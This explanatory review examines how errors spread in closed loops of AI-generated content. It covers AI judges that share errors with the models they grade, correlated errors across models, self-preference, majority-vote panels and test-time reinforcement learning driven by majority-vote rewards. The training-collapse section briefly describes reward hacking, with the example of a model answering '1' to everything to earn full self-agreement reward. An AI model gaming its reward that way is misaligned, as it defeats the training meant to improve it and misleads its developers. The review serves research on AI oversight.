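# Knowledge bubbles in closed loops of AI-generated content, and whether sparse human feedback can break them

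## The parts of the loop and what "knowledge bubble" means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and they now write a good deal of text themselves. A company may train its next model on articles that an earlier model wrote, use one model to grade another's answers, or let a chatbot look things up on pages that other chatbots produced. A closed loop is a system in which models' outputs return to them as training data, reward or context, with little input from outside. A knowledge bubble is a set of false or unsupported claims that a closed loop keeps accepting because its models share the error. The phrase is informal and has no settled source; most of the relevant research uses other names, such as model collapse or AI feedback. The practical problem is whether sparse human feedback, meaning human judgement on a small fraction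 of the system's output, can break such a bubble.

### One false date, two rounds

The simplest loop has four steps. A generator, the model that writes the content, produces an article. An AI judge, a model that scores, ranks or accepts another model's output, approves or rejects it. Approved articles go into a pool. Models then learn from the pool through retraining, or a search tool gives them pages from it as context while they answer.

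In a hypothetical example, a small town's bridge opened in 1921, according to its plaque and the town archive. An old web page mistakenly gave 1912, and both the generator and the judge were trained on copies of that page. The wrong date is now a shared error, a false claim that both models treat as true. In the first round, the generator writes 100 articles about the bridge, 60 with the wrong date and 40 with the right one. The judge approves 90% of the articles that say 1912 but only 50% of those that say 1921, because 1921 conflicts with its training data. The pool therefore receives 54 wrong articles and 20 right ones. Its false share, the fraction of its claims that are false, is 73%, counting only the opening date.

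In the second round, a new generator trained on that pool gives the two dates in the same proportions, so about 73 of its 100 articles are wrong. The same judge approves about 66 of the wrong articles and 14 of the correct ones, which raises the false share to 83%. If the judge had approved both dates equally often, the false share would have stayed at 60%. The whole rise comes from the judge's preference, which the example assumes is strong. How strong it is in real AI judges has to be measured.

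Letting the second-round judge search the pool before it decides makes things worse in a different way. The judge finds 54 articles that give 1912, in varied wording and with no visible connection to one another, but all of them descend from one typing mistake. The check looks careful, but it supports the error without anyone having read the plaque.

### Where false claims and approvals come from

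The wrong date came from a bad page, but a model can also produce one without a bad source. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces hallucinations partly to how language models predict the likely next word from statistical patterns in their training text, since a likely sentence may still be untrue. The rate varies with the subject. In one test Shao cites, on topics with broad scientific consensus, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references. Models with access to search results can still get things wrong, because the results can be misleading. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

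Approval enters a model's training as a reward, a number that training is designed to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. The raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They can read only a small fraction of what the model writes during training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a human would rate an output. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. A limited set of human comparisons therefore determines the rewards for a far larger number of outputs, and a false claim will score well if it is of a kind that raters tended to like.

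Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the raters with an AI judge. A model reads the two answers, often with written instructions on what to favour, and supplies the preference. This is cheap and fast. People still have influence through the instructions and through whatever the judge learned from human text, but nobody has to look at the individual answer. In the bridge example, the generator would earn more reward for 1912 than for 1921 and would shift towards 1912 directly, without a pool.

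### A falsehood that stays and a truth that disappears

Model collapse is the loss of rare content and accuracy when models are trained repeatedly on model output. Rare content is lost first, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous one's writing, and that sample can easily miss it. The problem in a knowledge bubble is a claim that persists and that models state with confidence. Shao combines the two in a sentence saying that AI-generated inaccuracies pollute later training data and so lead to collapse, but either can happen without the other. A judge with access to the town archive could keep 1912 out of the pool while the articles in it grew more alike. A pool could also retain its obscure subjects and unusual phrasing even though the wrong date appeared everywhere.

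Both can happen in one loop. If the bridge example ran for many more rounds, the right date would become so rare that some later pool might have lost it and contain a false date instead.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined both sameness and falsehood on the public web, using monthly samples of newly published English-language sites from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. Pages that the study's detector classed as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and months with more AI text had more similar pages overall (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation between a month's AI share and its rate of factual errors was −0.19, well within what chance would produce. With 33 monthly samples, a modest effect could easily escape notice, so this is only weak evidence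 against a link. Still, these data support growing sameness better than growing falsehood.

### Open and closed loops

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with regulating machines and processes. An open-loop system, such as a toaster on a timer, acts without regard to its results. A closed-loop system uses its results to adjust what it does next, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. Engineers value closed loops because feedback corrects errors, but only errors the sensor can detect. A thermostat that reads three degrees too low will keep a room three degrees too warm for as long as it runs. In a content loop, the AI judge is the sensor, and a shared error is a fault in that sensor.

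Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, used this distinction to argue for legal limits. An open-loop AI cannot improve itself, so a person has to improve it and can judge what it ought to do. A closed-loop AI can change without anyone making that judgement. Worley compared this to nuclear weapons, where an automatic "dead hand" launcher is potentially much more dangerous than a system that leaves the last decision to a human. Worley proposed a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guessed that it would make people perhaps 20% safer.

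Worley also listed difficulties: no real system is completely open, a chatbot with fixed weights can still close a loop through its memory, and two open-loop systems can form a closed one when somebody joins them. Something close to this last case happens on the web when one firm publishes chatbot text and another trains on web pages, creating a closed loop that neither planned.

In the comments under the post, Jordan Reynolds objected that the definition was too loose. Reynolds argued that a loop closes only when the output is evaluated against an objective and the evaluation goes back into the system. A chatbot that reads its own earlier words and continues from them doesn't meet that definition. Reynolds also pointed out that process manufacturers have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, within fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may change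 anything, and that self-driving cars depend on closed loops too. A general restriction would therefore affect a lot of ordinary industry. Another commenter called the proposal a non-starter because its safety came from crippling the technology. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work that way.

The comment most relevant to knowledge bubbles described a chatbot that researches each factual claim in its answers, stores the findings, and trains its successor only on text that agrees with them. The commenter recognized that once the research step accepts a false claim, the successor can no longer learn the true one, because the filter has removed it from the training data.

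Reynolds's definition is too narrow for AI-written content, because text that nobody has evaluated can also carry an error forward. But it does isolate what made the bridge example get worse, which was the judge's evaluation. Without it, the wrong date would have stayed at 60%.

### How much of the web models have written

Estimates of the share of web pages containing AI-written text range from a tenth to three quarters, largely because researchers have counted different things. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) based on statistical differences between human and AI writing, and counted every page that scored 0.2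 or more. In July 2026, that was 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's methodology, and these are not a random subset, so the higher figure is based on 1,500 pages at most. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them presumably false alarms.

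Law (2025), writing for Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, reported a much larger number in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages, one per domain, that its crawler first found in April 2025. It classified 2.5% as entirely AI text and 71.7% as a mixture, for a total of 74.2%. The total therefore depends almost entirely on finding AI passages inside human writing, which is what detectors do worst. Law acknowledges this weakness in *How Do AI Content Detectors Work?*, an interview with one of the company's data scientists, and Ahrefs' own detector failed on blended text in the company's comparison of detectors. The study gave no error rate for the detector, which Ahrefs was about to release to customers.

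In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a newer estimate that tries to correct for detector errors. They scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, and used labelled test texts to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss. They estimate that in August 2026, AI-generated or AI-edited text appeared on about 24% of all pages long enough to test, and on 32.8% of English-only pages. That is three times Pew's figure, although it comes from the same archive a month later and uses the same main detector. Different cut-offs probably explain part of the gap. The cut-off in the newer study flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so Pew's looks stricter and will have missed more AI writing.

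The corrected figure is the better one, but it depends on assumptions. Nobody has a labelled set of AI text from the web, so the statistical model can separate a change in the detector's hit rate from a change in the amount of AI text only by assuming that the hit rate changed little. The second detector did hardly better than chance on real pages. Visokay and colleagues also found that Open Pangram and a commercial detector from the same developer tend to miss the same texts. Pew had checked its results against another of that developer's commercial models and found 96% agreement, but this is less reassuring if both miss the same texts.

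AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole. Dolezal and colleagues classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-written or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The search-marketing firm Graphite estimates that roughly half of new articles are primarily AI-generated, a share that has changed little since early 2025. Even if the AI share of new pages stays level, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as older human writing makes up less of the total.

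AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 27.5% on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most central ones, and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains, so a developer who favours well-linked sources will probably take in less of it. These figures don't measure false claims, since a page can count as AI-edited because its author asked a chatbot to tidy the prose. AI output can also enter training by routes other than the web. Dolezal and colleagues expect the later stages of training to avoid the problem because they mostly use newly generated data, but if an AI judge supplies the preferences in those stages, that creates another loop.

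### Human-written data and human judgement

People can supply a loop with human-written data and human judgement. Human-written data is text written by people and used as training input, which adds material that the generator may have lost or never had. Human judgement is a person's rating or correction of an output, whoever wrote it, and it changes which material stays in the loop.

The first round of the bridge example shows the difference, again with hypothetical numbers. Sending ten human-written articles with the right date through the same judge would add five to the pool and lower the false share from 73% to 68%. If people instead judged ten approved articles picked at random, about seven would have the wrong date. Checking the archive and correcting those dates would lower the false share to about 63%, while only deleting the articles would lower it to 70%. Raters who consult the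 same search results as the judge may approve 1912 and change nothing. Human-written data can also fail, as it did with the joke about the bees, which a person wrote.

Having people judge more of the content adds only human judgement, except for any text they write in their corrections. Connecting the system to a public platform adds both human judgement and human text, since users vote, reply and post their own text. In either case, the supposed human may be a machine. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that people hired to annotate training data sometimes pass the work to AI models, and a developer who pays for human judgement then gets another AI judge's opinion.

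## How AI judges miss the errors they share with the generator

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted to grade. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt. It contains a question, two answers, and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge is also instructed not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence the result. It writes a short explanation, then gives A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

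The judge's prompt lists accuracy as a criterion but supplies nothing to check it against. The judge can catch an answer that contradicts itself or ignores the question, but it can check a fact such as a bridge's opening date only against what it learned in training. Developers who have the right answer can put it in the prompt, so that the judge only has to compare two texts. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used this kind of judge, and a human annotator agreed with 98.0% of its verdicts on questions with one right answer and 99.3% on questions with several. A loop that generates new articles has no reference answers for most of its claims.

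### What the judge can see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much it matters when a judge lacks the material that an output had to respect, such as a source article or a set of instructions. In most of their tests, the same judge graded the same outputs twice, once as an "informed" judge that saw this material and once as a "blind" judge that did not. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, dialogue, summaries, translation, instruction following, claim checking and arithmetic.

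One of their examples concerns the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to tell. The answer was fluent and cautious, nothing in its wording suggested an error, and the blind judge found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge could see the passages, it flagged the answer because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

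Three AI judges checked 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without seeing the document, the judges reached a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. With the document, the same judges reached 0.775 to 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more closed almost none of the gap between judging without the document and with it.

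Blind judges also raise a lot of false alarms. On sentences from news summaries, one flagged 93% of those with errors and 80% of the correct ones. In another test, a blind judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it was given the question and the answer, but only 20% when it was given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer, which it then checked the given answer against. They couldn't confirm this, because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, a judge with a wrong date in its training data would tend to reject the correct date, as the judge in the bridge example did half the time.

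To catch these errors, the judge needed the source the output came from. With only about a tenth of that source, the sentences nearest to the claims, it still found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. Giving it an unrelated document of similar length increased false alarms. Adding a correct human-written summary to the source article also made the judge worse, apparently because it marked sentences as wrong when the summary didn't cover them. On questions with a single correct answer, however, a reference answer helped.

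### Acting on bad reports

Some systems send the judge's comments back to the generator, which then revises its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a keyword, so they didn't need an AI judge to grade the revisions. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of their requirements. After one round of revision based on comments from a judge that saw only the response, that share fell to 70%. It was 87% when the models were told to revise without comments, 88% when they received an informed judge's comments, and 90% when they received an exact list of the failures from the checking program.

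The blind judge's comments led to about as many repairs as the bare instruction to revise (90 against 98), but they also caused the models to break 331 requirements they had already met, against 56 with the bare instruction. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had reported a fault that wasn't there, and the rest were side effects of edits made elsewhere. In a test on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

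A judge that can't see the instructions is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's general request but not the detailed requirements, as might happen if they were in a hidden system prompt, and the share still fell by 8 points. The loss was smaller on question answering, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Correct answers fell from 77% to 73%, about the same as the 74% after a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic problems, the bare instruction did the most harm, reducing correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while a blind judge's comments reduced them to 85%, a drop that could be due to chance. Acting on a blind judge's reports was therefore worse than leaving the output alone on two of the three datasets, but worse than revising without a report on only one.

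The harm from blind comments appeared again with a second judge model. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify that the predictions came before the results. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set. The revision results are among the stronger ones because the researchers scored them using programs and known answers.

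In the bridge example, a loop with comments could make a correct article wrong. The generator writes the right date, 1921, but the judge reports an error, and the generator changes the date to 1912.

### The same wrong answers

A judge without sources would still be useful if the falsehoods it had learned differed from the generator's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in this way on two public leaderboards where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models often agree just by being right. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually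 nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the models.

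They then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, a simple form of AI judging. The judge overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer was wrong in the same way. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answers were wrong. The judge sometimes overrated models from its own company the most.

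Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with judges that graded free-text answers. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to difficult problems as right or wrong, without a key. To measure how similar each judge was to each model, the researchers devised a score called CAPA, computed from multiple-choice versions of the same problems:

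CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two hypothetical models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree about 81.33% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time, their score is (0.90 − 0.8133) / (1 − 0.8133), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

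Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that reflects real quality, since accurate judges resemble other accurate models. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and the small Qwen model 41%. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike as capability rose. They note that their results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

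Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among all six frontier judges in the study, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as between judges from the same company (0.40).

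Some of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, because a wrong label makes every accurate judge look wrong on the same item. To check, Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels for a group of weaker judges, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is less reassuring for the frontier judges, which disagree with the key on only about 8% of pairs, so a few wrong labels could account for a good part of their shared "errors".

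### Self-preference is a separate bias

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other writers. A judge misses a shared error because of what the text claims, regardless of who wrote it. The bridge judge would approve a human-written article with the date 1912 as readily as one of its own.

Early studies reported strong self-preference. Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, had six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, score one another's answers and answers written by people. The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate the human ones. The paper concluded that when models choose training data, model-written text will gradually replace human text. But a model that wrote the better answer should give itself the higher score, and this kind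 of comparison can't separate accurate scoring from bias.

Later researchers have tried to control for answer quality when measuring self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced the DBG score, which takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts an independent "gold" judgement of that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argued that this still leaves a confound. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer, it has already failed that question, so it may be unable to recognize the right answer whoever wrote it. They reran four earlier studies and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured that answer just as much, self-preference could not be the reason.

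On average, this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the earlier studies had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges, such as Gemma 2 9B, still clearly favoured their own answers. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. It gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more. This is not very reassuring about knowledge bubbles, because a judge that can't answer a question will often accept a wrong answer from any source.

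Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had produced the work. When the work was labelled, judges raised their scores for work presented as their own and lowered them for work presented as someone else's, even when the labels were false. Developers can remove that effect by hiding the labels. A preference for related models may be harder to remove. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that still found a bias towards the judge's own model family after adjusting for answer quality. None of these corrections would stop a judge from approving an error it shares with the generator, such as 1912.

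### Why more judges may not help

A developer who distrusts one judge can use several and take a majority vote. Suppose each of five judges accepts a falsehood 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts a falsehood about 5.8% of the time (5.12% when exactly three judges fail, 0.64% when four do, and 0.03% when all five do). If all five judges make the same errors, the majority accepts a falsehood 20% of the time, as often as a single judge would.

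Real judges fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

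effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 at this correlation, however many judges are added.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets the panel fell 14 and 8 points short of what independent judges would have reached, and the best single judge beat it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors"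 are minority readings of an ambiguous sentence. A panel would probably score better on plain facts, though Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two answers.

To apply a correlation of 0.39 to the five-judge example, suppose the judges vote as a block on 39% of falsehoods and independently on the rest, with each judge still accepting 20% of both groups. The majority then accepts 0.39 × 20% plus 0.61 × 5.8%, or 11.3% of all falsehoods. Adding judges reduces only the second term, so the majority of even a thousand judges would accept 7.8%.

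Choosing judges that differ more makes their votes more independent, but this helps only if the added judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes on their main test, and that adding five small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) raised this to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the six frontier judges together but below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, where the frontier judges had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best.

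All of this assumes that a judge usually rejects the falsehood. If five judges with the bridge judge's approval rates (90% for the wrong date, 50% for the right one) voted independently, the majority would approve the wrong date 99% of the time and the right one only half the time. Majority voting removes occasional errors, but it makes an error that most of the judges already make even more likely.

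### The filter model

A small calculation shows what a judge does to the false share over many rounds. Let the judge accept true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b, and let f be the false share before judging. Out of all the claims, the judge accepts a fraction bf that is false and a fraction a(1 − f) that is true. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of falsehood among accepted claims:

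new odds = (b/a) × f/(1 − f) = (b/a) × old odds

If each new model reproduces what the judge accepted, the odds after n rounds are the starting odds times (b/a)^n.

A hypothetical judge that slightly prefers false claims accepts 80% of true claims (a = 0.80) and 88% of false ones (b = 0.88). If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the judge accepts 88 of them and 720 of the 900 true ones. The false share rises from 10% to 88/808, or 10.9%, which is easy to overlook. But the odds that a claim is false grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. They start at 1 to 9, or 0.111, and after ten rounds they are 0.111 × 1.1¹⁰ = 0.288, which is a false share of about 22%. After 24 rounds, more than half of the claims are false.

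Swapping the two rates reverses the process. With a = 0.88 and b = 0.80, the false share falls from 10% to about 4% in ten rounds and keeps falling. Only the ratio of the two rates matters in this model, so a very strict judge can make the pool worse and a lenient one can improve it. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to a judge's effect on the pool. The judge that accepts false claims slightly more often than true ones still judges 73% of claims correctly in the first round, because most claims are true and it accepts most of those.

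Published results give an idea of how often AI judges accept correct and incorrect answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters used official answers to grade GPT-4o's responses to legal questions, and an AI judge graded the same responses. The judge accepted 85% of the responses that the raters considered correct and about 3% of those they considered incorrect. Kumar and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation if a claim counts as accepted when the judge doesn't flag it.

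| Material judged | a | b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Claims, document hidden (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Claims, document shown (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| News summary sentences, article hidden (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| News summary sentences, article shown (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

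Every ratio is below 1, so under the model's assumptions each of these judges would reduce falsehood in a loop, even when it can't see the source. On news summaries, the judge without the article would also discard 80% of the correct sentences. These results are evidence against the claim that AI judging generally makes falsehood grow.

But each ratio is an average over many errors, and a knowledge bubble consists of the errors the judge also makes. In Kim and colleagues' grading test, a judge whose own answer is a particular wrong option accepts every copy of that option and rejects every correct answer, so for that question a is 0 and b is 1. The same judge can remove most falsehoods from a pool while the few it shares with the generator become more common.

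The model makes several other simplifying assumptions. The two rates stay fixed from round to round, although a developer might replace the judge or train it on the same pool. Each new pool replaces the old one. If older material stayed in, the false share would change more slowly. The pool is large enough that chance has a negligible effect. The loop includes no human-written data or human judgement, and nobody uses the judge's votes as a reward.

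The model also assumes that the generator copies the accepted mix exactly and adds no new errors. Suppose instead that each new generator turns 1% of the true claims into false ones before the judge sees them. With a = 0.88 and b = 0.80, the false share then stays at about 10%, where it started, instead of falling towards zero, because the judge removes false claims only as fast as the generator produces them.

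## What happens when agreement among models becomes the reward

In the filter model, the judge only removes claims, and the next generator copies what is left. A developer can also train the generator on the votes. A peer reward is a training reward based on other models' votes, or on agreement among one model's own answers, without a known correct answer. Peer rewards are attractive because answer keys are expensive, and nobody may be able to write one for the hardest problems.

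### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced a simple version called test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions that it will later face in the test, but without their answers. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer, usually a number, and takes the most common result as the label.
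3. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the 64 answers to save computation. The updated model then answers again, so the label can change.

Two hypothetical questions show the effect of rewarding agreement. On question A, the model gives the right answer 55% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time. On question B, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25%. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged.

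| Updates | A: right answer | B: right answer | B: common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 65% | 24% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 8% | 86% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 98% |

As in the filter model, the odds of the favoured answer grow by a constant factor, but here the favoured answer is whichever one the model already gives most often. After ten updates the model's votes are almost unanimous on both questions, so the votes alone don't show which question it gets wrong.

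The table assumes that the vote always picks the model's most common answer, but with 64 samples it sometimes doesn't. The wrong answer would win about 21% of the time on question A, and the right answer would win about 8% of the time on question B. With 1,000 samples, each of these outcomes would happen less than 0.1% of the time. More sampling therefore makes the right answer more likely to win on question A but almost eliminates its chance of winning on question B.

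Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability p and m samples vote, the chance that the vote differs from the model's true favourite is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, whether the favourite is right or wrong. When p is below one half, a large vote almost guarantees a wrong label. Wang and colleagues add that a decisive majority looks just as reliable when it is wrong, so detecting the error generally takes supervision from outside the model.

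### Large gains in mathematics

The method has often worked very well. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. On the easier MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what training with the correct answers achieved. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

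The simple model above can't explain all of this. It treats every question separately, so accuracy after long training would equal the share of questions on which the right answer was initially the most common. But on one set of competition problems, a smaller model's individual answers ended up more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. The same weights produce the answers to all the questions, so training on one question can improve the answers to another, and the improved model's majority votes then provide better labels.

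Zuo and colleagues also noticed that wrong labels did less damage than they expected. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of all answers. Even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly earned a reward of 0.

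Rewards can be mostly accurate, as with that 92%, and still reinforce a wrong answer. Take 100 hypothetical answers, of which 5 are right, 17 share one wrong result and 78 are scattered over other wrong results. The vote picks the shared wrong result as the label. The 78 scattered answers correctly earn nothing, so 78% of the rewards are accurate, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer and the 5 right answers earn nothing. With enough repetition, this question ends up like question B.

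Much of the improvement probably came from abilities the models already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. This small difference suggests that many of its failures had little to do with mathematics. After training on each level separately, it solved 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers to the easiest problems were about a quarter as long. Wang and colleagues started from a version of the same model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before any voting, close to the 73.0% that Zuo and colleagues' version reached after training. Voting then added 4.7 points. The two teams' tests differed slightly, so the comparison is rough.

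He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), whose team included the original method's lead author, reached a similar conclusion through theory and experiment in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They argue that training a model on any reward derived from its own outputs "sharpens" it, amplifying its existing preferences without discovering new knowledge. This helps when the model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

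### Losses and collapse

Wang and colleagues ran majority-vote training on five small models and six tests, with a fixed amount of training for each test. They reported the final result rather than the best one reached during training, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs and fell in 4, and the other 3 collapsed before the end. In the worst completed run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

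All four falls were on the two multiple-choice tests. One possible reason is that wrong answers can't spread out much when there are only a few options, so the most popular wrong answer gets more of the votes. Shared errors such as 1912 may also concentrate votes on one wrong answer.

A model can also raise its reward without solving anything, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that answered "1" to every question would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training on self-agreement at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. But they also saw models give consistent answers at the expense of correct ones, with a risk that performance would eventually collapse.

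There doesn't seem to be a safe number of training steps. He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every self-generated reward they tested, and the timing depended more on what the model knew at the start than on the training settings. In some cases the fall comes early. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 700 mathematics problems to test Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for being confident in its own words. Training collapsed in several experiments within three passes over the problems, or roughly 260 updates. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the best saved version averaged 2.2% on four tests, down from 23.7% before training.

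Confidence appears to be a riskier reward than agreement. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, another method that rewards confidence collapsed in 11 of 30 runs, while majority voting collapsed in 3. Majority voting rewards an answer only if it matches other samples, but a model can become more confident in a single answer without that check.

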